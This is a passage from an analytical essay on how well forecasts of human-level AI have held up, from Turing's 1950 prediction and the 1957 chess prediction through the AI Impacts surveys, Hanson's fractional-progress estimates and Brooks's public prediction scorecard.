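The fitted curves also distort the answers somewhat. A gamma distribution can match two of a person's three points exactly but usually not all three. One respondent gave an event a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98 percent. Adamczewski replaced these curves with more flexible ones and found that the combined dates hardly changed, so this distortion affects the dates much less than the choice of question does.

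He proposes combining the answers to both questions and using the median probability for each year instead of the mean. This gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He would rather publish 2048 and 2103, along with the extent of disagreement, than 2073. For 2048, the middle half of the experts gave probabilities from 1 to 60 percent.

Merging would at least make it harder to quote selectively. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date had received far wider coverage than the date for full automation, so most readers have seen only the shorter estimate. But if respondents thought the two questions described different events, 2073 isn't an answer to either. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement, and very low confidence that the median is better than the mean.

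### Regional differences and a year of news

In the 2016 survey, the forecasts also differed by region. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia put HLMI 30 years away, while those who had been undergraduates in North America put it 74 years away. For the two countries with the most respondents, China and the United States, the medians were 28 and 76 years. Seniority and citation counts did not predict a respondent's date. The respondents all publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, and many of those from Asia had since moved elsewhere, so the difference probably reflects general outlook more than technical knowledge.

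The regional difference doesn't explain the gap between the two questions, because the gap appears within each region. The Asian group predicted full automation in 104 years and the North American group in 169. By 2023, Asian respondents' date for HLMI was only 11 years earlier than the date for all other respondents combined. This is not quite the same comparison, but it suggests that the regional difference has shrunk.

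Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The change was too large to be sampling noise, and it doesn't seem to come from the four added venues, whose authors had similar opinions to the rest. The change is smaller than the 17-year difference between asking for a year and asking for a probability, but both surveys used the same mix of questions, so wording can't have caused it.

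Dates for more remote events moved further. The average date for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, came forward by one year, while the date for full automation came forward by 48 years. It was reasonable for researchers to revise their forecasts after a year like that, but one year's news could hardly have moved the date for full automation so far unless the 2022 date had rested on very little.

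### What the averages are worth

This suggests that many respondents made up a number when they saw the question. They had little time to do otherwise, since the 2016 survey took about 12 minutes and contained many other questions. Other answers are also hard to reconcile. The median respondent in 2023 gave only a 10 percent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls this senseless because machines that beat people at everything would not beat them by just a little. His objection depends on what "vastly" means, but machines that are better at every task are also better at AI research, so it's hard to see why they would stay only slightly ahead.

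Averages of such answers can still be informative, because if each guess combines some knowledge with a lot of random error, much of the error cancels across thousands of guesses. The results are also fairly stable when the question stays the same. Grace and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh with an almost identical HLMI question, in which the median date was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, compared with 2057 for their own respondents. But averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If the wording pushes the whole sample towards later dates, a sample ten times as large would make the estimate look more precise without making it more accurate.

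Grace and colleagues acknowledge that in a long-running study of political forecasting, experts did worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They think AI researchers may do better because long-term technical progress has been very regular in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, even though individual breakthroughs are unpredictable. Researchers who know such trends could use them in their forecasts, which would help most with questions about measured performance. It's less clear which trend a respondent would extend to estimate when every job will be automated. The surveys also include short-range milestones, which allow a direct check on respondents' accuracy.

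In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*, Katja Grace makes a more modest case for the forecasts. She sees little reason to think them highly reliable and would prefer trustworthy quantitative models where they exist. Where none exist, she argues, people deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology already rely on guesses about the future, and the guesses of many relatively well-informed people are often better than the decision-makers' own unacknowledged ones. She also thinks uncertain answers can refute confident claims, such as the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction, which the surveys show to be false.

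The surveys refute the claim that AI researchers agree human-level AI is centuries away, and also the claim that they agree it is imminent. They give much weaker support for a particular year, because choosing between 2047 and 2116 depends on which of two nearly equivalent questions one prefers.

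## How did the estimates of 1950 to 1990 turn out?

None of the well-known predictions of human-level AI made from 1950 to 1990 whose dates have passed came true on time. Several were narrower or more hedged than they appear in later retellings, and the man credited with the boldest one denied having made it. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many early predictions for what is now Coefficient Giving, to find out how optimistic the field had really been and whether forecasters today should adjust their views because of it.

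| Forecaster | What would exist | Stated wait | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing, 1950 | Computers that fool a questioner three times in ten | About 50 years | About 2000 | Missed, arguably met in the 2020s |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | A computer as world chess champion | 10 years | 1967 | Met in 1997 |
| I. J. Good, 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 13 to 30 years | 1972–1989 | Missed |
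| Herbert Simon, 1960 | Machines capable of any human work | 20 years | 1980 | Still unmet |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest problems of science | 16 years | 1978 | Still unmet |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | AI "substantially solved" | A generation | The 1990s | Missed |
| Hans Moravec, 1988 | Human-level AI | 22 years | 2010 | Missed |

### Turing's fifty years

The mathematician Alan Turing predicted something much more modest than human-level AI. In his "imitation game" (Turing, 1950), a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, programmers could make computers play so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70 percent chance of identifying the two correctly after five minutes.

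Turing's argument was mainly about hardware. Estimates of the brain's storage ran from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits. Turing favoured the low end and thought most of it held visual impressions, so 10⁹ digits should be enough for a conversation. Machines with 10⁷ digits were already practicable in 1950, and he considered them fast enough. The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working steadily at that rate might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. Working every day, they would produce about 1.1 billion digits, which is about the storage he thought necessary.

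Turing assumed the fifty years in this calculation and worked out the number of workers from it. If he had assumed 120 workers, the same calculation would have given twenty-five years. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view, and he gave almost no explanation for the date.

Two years later he gave a much longer estimate. In a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, his colleague Max Newman suggested it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred". Turing agreed and said "at least 100 years". IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* therefore calls it a myth that Turing expected a machine to pass his test around 2000. This is fair if passing means surviving unlimited questions, but in a 1951 BBC talk he thought it probable that by the end of the century people would find it extremely difficult to guess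 whether typed answers came from a man or a machine. Like the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, he gave very different dates for similar-sounding events.

The 1950 prediction had not come true by 2000, as it should have. At the January 2000 round of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's test, judges mistook people for computers ten times and never mistook a computer for a person. In a five-minute typed conversation, an average person would often take a chatbot of 2025 or 2026 for a human. If that counts, Turing's fifty years should have been about seventy-five. The 1952 estimate can't be judged too short before 2052, but it will have been too long if a machine can pass for human under unrestricted questioning before then.

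### Ten years for chess

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell published it as their joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). It contained four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value, and one would discover and prove an important new theorem. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

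The chess prediction is the easiest to check because a match can settle it. The strongest programs of 1968 still played well below master level, according to AGIRecord, an anonymous website that collects failed AI predictions. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match. No title was at stake, but this is clearly what Simon and Newell had in mind. Computers did overtake the best human players, but it took 40 years from the speech, or 39 from its publication, about four times as long as the ten years predicted.

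Newell and Simon seem to have extrapolated from the chess program they wrote at RAND with their colleague Shaw. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes a recollection by someone who had read about the program, believed the prediction was based on it, and laughed because he knew too much about chess. The recollection gets the year of the speech wrong, so it isn't the best evidence, but the objection is sound. A chess player has about 30 legal moves each turn, and a game lasts about 80 moves counting both sides, which makes roughly 10¹¹⁸ possible sequences. A program that plays passable chess ignores nearly all of them, but that doesn't show how much more work it will take to ignore the right ones as reliably as a champion does.

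Others objected straight away, including the mathematician Richard Bellman. According to Simon and Newell's reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), he thought the predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

The music and theorem predictions are harder to put a date on because people can disagree about which critics to ask and which theorems are important. The psychology prediction failed outright, since most psychologists went on writing theories in words and equations. Those who made the prediction were developing theories written as programs themselves. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory to predict how a problem solver performs on specified tasks and to explain which processes and mechanisms produce that performance. A running program can do both.

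### Machines that could do any work

Simon's most quoted prediction, written in 1960, was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines* dates it to 1965, which would move the deadline from 1980 to 1985.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was talking about human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest comparative advantage, such as manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that machines can also do, just as a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still does better to leave the typing to him. The context therefore makes Simon's forecast for employment more moderate, but not his technical claim, which was wrong in 1980 and is still wrong in 2026.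 He was better at predicting which work people would keep longest, at least for manual jobs, because robots that can work in rough and unpredictable places are still hard to build.

I. J. Good was more careful about uncertainty, but his forecasts were still wrong. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", assuming that it came within a century at all. Three years later he predicted that machines would be tackling the hardest problems of science by 1978. He argued that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but human forms existed for only the last million, so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, and one with that of a baby Newton only slightly more than that. He put the total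 at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

Good was probably right that much of the difficulty lies in abilities that people share with animals. But his estimate of sixteen years can't have come from that argument, which doesn't include how fast engineers were approaching a lizard's abilities. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years, his forecast horizon had grown from 16 to 24 years, and even the late end of the new range, 2004, is long past.

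Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was then 33, and he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". As evidence he listed machines that already played games, learned to play them, handled abstract mathematical problems and dealt with expressions in ordinary language. The list was accurate, but each program worked only on small, carefully chosen problems. A 1982 article in Fortune, which Muehlhauser quotes, called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy", because it treats any simple program that works as early progress towards a machine with practical intelligence.

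These predictions were too short by different factors, so forecasters can't correct for the error with a single multiplier. The factor was about four for chess and, on a generous reading, about one and a half for Turing's prediction. Multiplying by four would move Simon's twenty-year forecast to 2040 and Good's sixteen-year forecast to 2026. Nobody can calculate the true factor for either forecast until the machines it predicted exist, and the known factors come only from predictions that eventually came true.

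### The quotation Minsky denied

In November 1970 Life magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. Darrach wrote that other researchers thought this somewhat wishful and asked for fifteen years.

Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when he saw it in print, and in an interview published in 1997 he called it "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Muehlhauser also points out errors in the article that readers can check. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot Shakey, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions from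 Earth. According to one history of the field, the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

Minsky later said that he had agreed with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. This may be hindsight, because the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range is from 1981, and the earliest similar remark by McCarthy is from 1977. Nobody can be sure what Minsky told Darrach, so the quotation is too doubtful to count as a failed prediction of his. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless cite the article as their example of a claim that AI is just around the corner.

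### What the rest of the field expected

The field's reputation for wild optimism is based on the forecasts of very few people. Of the 65 individual forecasts that Muehlhauser sorted by author, only five came from the earliest AI scientists. Most early publications contain no estimate of how long human-level AI would take. Muehlhauser still concludes that some founders expected it within a couple of decades. Moravec, for instance, recalled that McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in ten years.

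Some people who heard these predictions doubted them. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that Pierce's picture of computing was almost completely false because it was based on the machines of the day. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered bets on what an existing IBM computer could eventually do, Pierce asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was someone whose opinion carried at least as much weight as Simon's or Minsky's. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

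Muehlhauser guesses that he might have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours studying the field in those years, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He acknowledges that it is hard to know this about oneself, especially in hindsight. People also took long-range forecasting more seriously then. RAND had invented the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. Its best-known early Delphi study, by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, came out in 1964, decades before the main research on how badly experts predict.

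The best evidence of general opinion is a 1972 poll. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. In Muehlhauser's version of the results, 27 percent said twenty years or less, 32 percent said between twenty and fifty years, and 42 percent said more than fifty.

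Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report the same poll with lower figures, including 19 percent for fifty years and 25 percent for longer. Their percentages add up to only 62, so they are probably counts of respondents. If sixty people answered the question, 19 and 25 respondents would be 32 and 42 percent, the same as in the other version.

The first group was wrong by 1992, and the second was almost certainly wrong by 2022. The largest group, which answered "more than fifty years", has not been wrong yet, but that answer is easy to get right because it has no upper limit. Even so, about three in four of these scientists expected to wait more than twenty years, which doesn't fit the idea that the field always promised AI in two decades.

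Predictions with specific dates became rare after that. Muehlhauser counts only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three projected when growing computing power would match an estimate of the brain's. Moravec's 1988 forecast was for 2010, according to Timelines Wiki. The 1980s boom was in expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions on one narrow task, such as configuring orders for new computers. In 1984, near the height of the boom, senior researchers held a panel to caution colleagues against overselling, and its chairman, Drew McDermott, warned of an "AI winter".

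### Late, or wrong about the problem

Simon and Newell knew what a chess champion was but underestimated how much work it would take to build one. Many people who predicted human-level AI misjudged what kind of work it would take, partly because of chess. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck report that early researchers expected great chess playing to contain the core of human intelligence. If those researchers had been right, human-level AI should have followed soon after Deep Blue's win in 1997. But Deep Blue won mainly by searching an enormous number of positions very quickly, and it could only play chess.

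Abilities that people use without effort turned out to be much harder to program. In 1961 Shannon listed pattern recognition, judgement and insight among the things that were unusually difficult for computers. Two years later he wrote that first-rate translation would require machines to have at least a primitive notion of what a text meant. A US advisory committee reported in 1966 that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one, and the government stopped funding the work. Translators constantly use common sense, for example to decide what "it" refers to, and nobody knew how to write common sense down as rules.

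Someone who leaves out perception and common sense is estimating a different, smaller task, and no correction factor can fix that estimate. McCarthy seems to have understood this by 1977, when he said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and might take "five to 500 years". He asked for "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first.

Pessimists could misunderstand the problem too. In a 1961 book, the librarian Mortimer Taube used Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal logic, to argue against machine intelligence, but he didn't explain why the human brain escapes the same limits. Dreyfus did much better. Muehlhauser expected to dislike Dreyfus's 1965 report for RAND but found its criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers hardly responded to the report and often misrepresented it when they did. Armstrong and colleagues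 think Dreyfus could have improved the field if he had been less hostile to the people in it.

Some of the old predictions look better now that the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 can translate, describe photographs, write programs and answer questions in ordinary language. Minsky's 1967 claim looks about thirty years too early, or more if one thinks that many "compartments of intellect" are still beyond machines. These systems help Simon's prediction much less, because it covers any work that people can do, including physical jobs.

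Some remarks about method proved more accurate than any of the dates. Turing thought writing the whole program by hand would be too slow, and suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. Shannon expected that machines good at recognising patterns would need a new design in which no single component has a simple, describable function. Both descriptions fit present systems, which are neural networks made of many simple connected units that learn from examples.

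Later events give Minsky's prediction no such support. The programs he cited as evidence in 1967 mostly followed rules that people had written, and that approach did not lead to present systems. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published a book proving that simple neural networks had serious limits. Funding for neural network research then "dwindled to almost nothing", according to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

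## What supports estimates of a century or more, and how have they fared?

Most estimates of a century or more come with little evidence. Early forecasters mostly expected AI far too soon, but their errors don't show that the long estimates are right. The survey medians of about a century for full automation depend heavily on how the question is worded. The best-supported long estimate comes from Robin Hanson, who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and whose method implies a wait of several centuries.

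### Hanson's question about the past twenty years

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson asked researchers how far their subfields had come toward human-level ability in the past twenty years. He asked only people who had worked in their subfields for at least that long, so they had seen the progress they were judging, unlike the arrival of human-level AI. He first asked a few colleagues at a 2012 conference on probability in AI, who roughly agreed with his own guess of 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. He concluded that at current rates human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and he kept adding answers until 2017.

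A subfield that covers 5 percent of the distance in 20 years has 20 ÷ 0.05 − 20 = 380 years left at the same pace, and one that covers 10 percent has 180 years left. The table applies this calculation to some of the answers listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), which it updated as new answers came in.

| Subfield | Respondent | Covered in 20 years | Years left at the same pace |
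|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013 | Already past human level | 0 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | 80 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | 380 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Explanations that people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

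AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) calculates a median wait of 372 years from 2020, or until 2392, using all the answers. This figure is less precise than it looks because there are only about fifteen answers. The median is the eighth, which appears to be Mitchell's estimate of 380 years from 2012, less the eight years that had passed by 2020. The next two shorter waits are about 240 and 176 years, so four more answers from fast-moving subfields would have more than halved the median.

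Hanson also had no system for choosing whom to ask. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described the sample as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, suggested that because there were so few answers, they might happen to have come from slow subfields or from researchers who are hard to impress. Hanson did ask about each field as people defined it twenty years earlier, which guarded against the bias of respondents drawing its boundaries around whatever had since worked.

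Even if the answers about subfields are accurate, using them to estimate when human-level AI will arrive requires an assumption about how many subfields must reach human ability first. AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human ability. If every subfield must reach it, the date depends on the slowest one, and the estimate is nearly 4,000 years.

A larger survey produced a much shorter estimate. In 2016, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question, and the 107 usable answers imply a median wait of 36 years from 2020. Hanson replied that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested filtering the new sample the same way.

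| Time in subfield (2016 survey) | Respondents | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

So Hanson's reply explains much of the difference, and there is still an estimate of more than a century, though it is based on eight people's answers. Experienced researchers may imply longer waits because most of the progress was recent, so their twenty-year average includes many slow years. Two-thirds of the respondents did say that progress had been accelerating. Or newer researchers may overrate the advances they witnessed. We can't tell from the answers which explanation is right, and the answers are not very consistent. The whole field can hardly reach human level before its parts do, yet respondents who described machine learning as a whole implied 32 years, while those who described a narrow subfield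 implied 44.

### What "the same pace" assumes

The main objection to Hanson's calculation concerns computing power. The amount available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before his first survey. If that growth helped produce the 5 percent, then keeping up that pace requires another thousandfold increase every twenty years, or a factor of about 10⁵⁶ over 372 years.

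A more careful version assumes that computing prices keep falling tenfold every 7.7 years, as they have historically, and that the world economy grows 3.5 percent a year. Computation would still grow by a factor of more than 10⁵³. GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, so the largest training run in 2392 would use at least 10⁷⁶. Conventional computers could not perform that many operations even with the energy from all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less computation, which makes it hard to believe that engineers will need so much.

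This objection is strong against 372 years but weaker against the 142 years that the eight veterans implied. For 142 years, the same calculation gives about 10⁴³ operations, which is enormous but not absurd. The objection also assumes that computing power limits progress. Someone who thinks the field is short of ideas could reject that, but would then need a reason to expect ideas to arrive at a steady rate for four centuries. Hanson can't easily make that argument, since he has suggested that better algorithms come largely from better hardware. He seems to accept instead that human-level AI needs vastly more computing power, and he measures the wait in doublings of the world economy as well as in years. Three centuries at present growth rates is about twenty doublings, and a faster-growing economy would complete them sooner.

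A second difficulty is that respondents are estimating a fraction of a whole that nobody has seen. Suppose that ability in some subfield doubles every two years and after twenty years has reached 5 percent of the human level. It then needs only 4.3 more doublings, or about nine years, to reach the human level. At a constant rate, the remaining 95 percent would take 380 years. To choose between these forecasts, a respondent would have to know how ability grows near the human level, which nobody had observed in 2012. The doubling assumption isn't reliable either. Applied to Mitchell's answer, it would have put human-level analogical reasoning in 2021.

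Some estimates in the table have since fared much better than others. At the 2012 conference, the demonstration that most impressed Hanson was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 601 of its 2,247 sentences as true. Cardie's and Kautz's answers implied another 80 and 180 years for language, but within about a decade language models could translate, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject. Few people would now say that the field still has most of the way to go. The estimates for robotic hands have held up much better, since robots still handle unfamiliar objects far worse than people do. Hanson's method seems to have failed where researchers could train large networks on huge amounts of existing text, which nobody in his sample could have inferred from the previous twenty years.

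He kept the conclusion. AI Impacts reports that he thinks AI is at least a century away, perhaps several, and doubts that progress will come in jumps large enough to surprise people.

### Brooks and the year 2200

Rodney Brooks gave the latest date on Ford's list, 2200, but called it "just a guess". His reasons come from decades of building robots. He told Ford that no robot could match an insect's ability to learn from a few examples and adapt to its surroundings. Robot hands were so limited that a person with a cheap plastic grabber could outdo any of them, while assembling one piece of IKEA furniture had taken him about 200 different dexterous actions. AI programs also had no memory of experience from one day to the next, and he called them idiot savants "living in a sea of now". His research community had worked on such problems in the 1980s and 1990s, and he saw little progress since.

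Brooks also has a rule of thumb that a practical product comes about thirty years after the first laboratory demonstration. A car drove itself on a motorway near Munich in 1987, but in 2018 nobody could yet buy a self-driving car. Since no laboratory had demonstrated human-level AI in 2018, a product would come no earlier than 2048 by this rule, which doesn't cover the time until the demonstration. Brooks thinks the demonstration will require hundreds of new algorithms and that nobody can predict when they will appear. That is a good reason to be uncertain about the date, but not a reason to prefer 2200 to 2100 or 2400.

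Brooks soon wanted a later date, and wrote in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019) that he wished he had said 2300. He argued that human-level AI must be able to drive a car, so it can't arrive before fully self-driving cars do. Chris Urmson, who used to lead Google's self-driving project, expected those cars to join the roads gradually over 30 to 50 years. That would make 2049 to 2069 the earliest dates for human-level AI. Brooks concluded that the experts on Ford's list were on average "wildly optimistic", but their average was 2099, well after both dates. A reader also pointed out that Urmson expected small driverless services within five years, so the 30 to 50 years may describe how long the cars take to spread. Brooks disagreed and thought Urmson meant cars able to drive anywhere.

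Brooks is unusual in checking his forecasts in public. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that an event will happen "no earlier than" a given year. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judges that they have held up well and that he was, if anything, a little too optimistic. In a further update published after late July, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settles seven forecasts dated 2026 to 2028 ahead of time. He counts six, all of the "no earlier than" kind, as correct because the events can no longer happen early enough to prove him wrong. For example, he had predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and the leading company, Waymo, was aiming for ten by the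 end of 2026. He concedes that he was too optimistic in the seventh, which predicted that paying customers would be making suborbital flights more than once a week by 2026. Nineteen predictions remain open, and he expects five of those events not to happen before 2050.

This is a better record than most forecasters have, though Brooks scores his own predictions, sometimes generously. He predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts large language models as that next big thing, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. But language models are deep learning by the definition he had agreed on with Ford, which was neural networks with many layers, trained by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting their connections to reduce errors.

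Brooks also predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose where to get in and out, even within part of one major American city, before 2032. He treats this prediction as undecided because Waymo's staff can give its cars instructions remotely. If Waymo's cars count as driverless, the prediction was wrong by at least six years. He thinks his dates of 2030 and 2035 for home robot products may be too early.

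The scorecard supports Brooks's general view that new technology takes longer to deploy than its promoters claim, but it offers much less support for the 2200 estimate. Deployment depends on regulation, costs and rare failures on the road, whereas Ford asked when human-level AI would exist at all. Brooks himself says that research ideas, hype and large-scale deployment advance at very different speeds, and that people mistakenly treat them as one.

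### Ng's "hundreds of years"

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research project and was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, often appears among the people who put human-level AI centuries away. Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem*, quotes him among predictions for human-level AI and calls him very sceptical. One of the quotations comes from Splinter's early 2015 interview *The case against killer robots* and reads differently in context.

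The interviewer asked whether Ng foresaw sentient AI in forty years. Ng replied that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and gave no date. He then said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil because, although some AI might do so "hundreds of years from now, maybe thousands of years from now", that was too far off for him to work on productively. He compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Later in the interview, he said it might also take "hundreds of years" for computers to become creative.

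Ng repeated the Mars comparison at a conference in March 2016, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016), and again to Ford in 2018. By then he hoped that people would have colonised Mars within a century, whereas in 2015 he had spoken of hundreds of years. It seems unlikely that either number came from a calculation. His opinion of the danger changed less. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he considered talk of an existential threat vastly exaggerated, but someone could hold that view while expecting human-level AI next year.

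The one piece of technical evidence Ng offered in 2015 has held up poorly. Translation systems had by then processed more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng inferred that people learn by a very different method. That may still be true, but machine translation has since improved enormously without anyone first discovering how people learn.

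### A hundred years for Go

One estimate of a century has already proved too long. In July 1997, less than three months after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, as saying that it might be a hundred years or longer before a computer beat humans at Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. That took under nineteen years, so Hut's estimate of a hundred was too long by a factor of about five. Simon and Newell had erred in the other direction with chess, which took four times as long as the ten years they predicted.

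Hut had sensible grounds for his estimate, since a reasonably intelligent person could learn Go and beat every existing program within a few months. Deep Blue's method did not transfer to Go, because a player has many more possible moves each turn and programmers had no good formula for telling who was ahead. AlphaGo learned to judge positions with deep neural networks. Researchers had developed the basic method for training such networks in the 1980s, so the central idea was already available when Hut spoke. Brooks told Ford that most of the field had written that idea off along with a hundred others, and that nobody could have predicted which of them would succeed. He uses this history to argue against expecting breakthroughs soon, but it is an equally good reason not to be confident that they are far away.

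People often cite two older stories alongside the Go prediction. Wilbur Wright said in a 1908 speech that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. They flew in December 1903. The story is sound, but it rests on Wilbur's own self-deprecating recollection, and he made the remark after a discouraging season of glider trials. Ernest Rutherford's 1933 dismissal of atomic energy fits less well because he gave no number of years. Physicists achieved a controlled chain reaction in 1942, but Rutherford was right about the experiments he was discussing, which used far more energy than they released. Both cases at least show that leading experts can overestimate how far off a breakthrough is.

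### Why only the failures are visible

Examples like these may make long estimates look worse than they are. An early solution can prove a hundred-year forecast wrong at any time, but nobody can confirm the forecast until the hundred years have passed. The only century estimates from 1997 that anyone can score today are therefore those that turned out too long. The failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied had the opposite bias, towards short forecasts.

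A simple case shows the size of the effect. Suppose that in 1997 a hundred perfectly calibrated people each gave a median wait of a hundred years for a different problem. If each problem had a constant hazard rate, about 0.7 percent a year, researchers would have solved about twelve of them by 2016. Anyone who then looked only at the settled cases would find twelve failed forecasts and no successful ones. The other 88 forecasts would still be open, and most people would have forgotten them. Judging whether such forecasters are too pessimistic requires the full list of a hundred, but people tend to remember a prediction like Hut's only because it failed. The history of mathematics shows that some problems do take centuries.

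How strongly an early solution counts against a forecast also depends on what the forecaster claimed. Hanson wrote in 2012 that there was "probably" at least a century to go, and human-level AI in 2040 would count heavily against that. Brooks gave 2200 as his median year, which formally makes earlier and later arrival equally likely. Hut said only that it might take a hundred years. A forecast hedged like this can hardly be wrong, so readers learn little from it.

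Intermediate predictions can make a long estimate testable within a lifetime. Brooks's annual reviews will cover only the first 32 of the 182 years he gave Ford, but his list includes some earlier milestones. He expects no AI system with a mouse's sense of ongoing existence before 2030, no robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048, and none that understands people as a six-year-old does before 2050. If a robot as capable as a dog appeared in 2032, the guess of 2200 would look much too late. If none has appeared by 2050, human-level AI in the twenty-first century will look less likely, but it will be almost as hard to choose between 2100 and 2200 as it was in 2018.

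## How accurate are technology forecasts made twenty or more years ahead?

Researchers who check old technology forecasts report success rates from 14 to 76 percent, and much of the difference comes from what they count as a success. They check whole lists of forecasts, not just memorable failures like Piet Hut's. Few of these forecasts are about AI, but they show how well people have predicted technology decades ahead.

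### Military technology in 2020

The highest accuracy figure comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). Alexander Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Philip Perconti was its director. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020 and kept five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, the findings of a group of army officers, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a novel by Ralph Peters, an army intelligence officer.

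They took 81 statements from these sources, including that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions and that swarms of armed drones would destroy ground targets. They left out anything too vague to check. If a source said that a technology might be available if research went well, they rewrote this as a plain assertion that it would be available by 2020.

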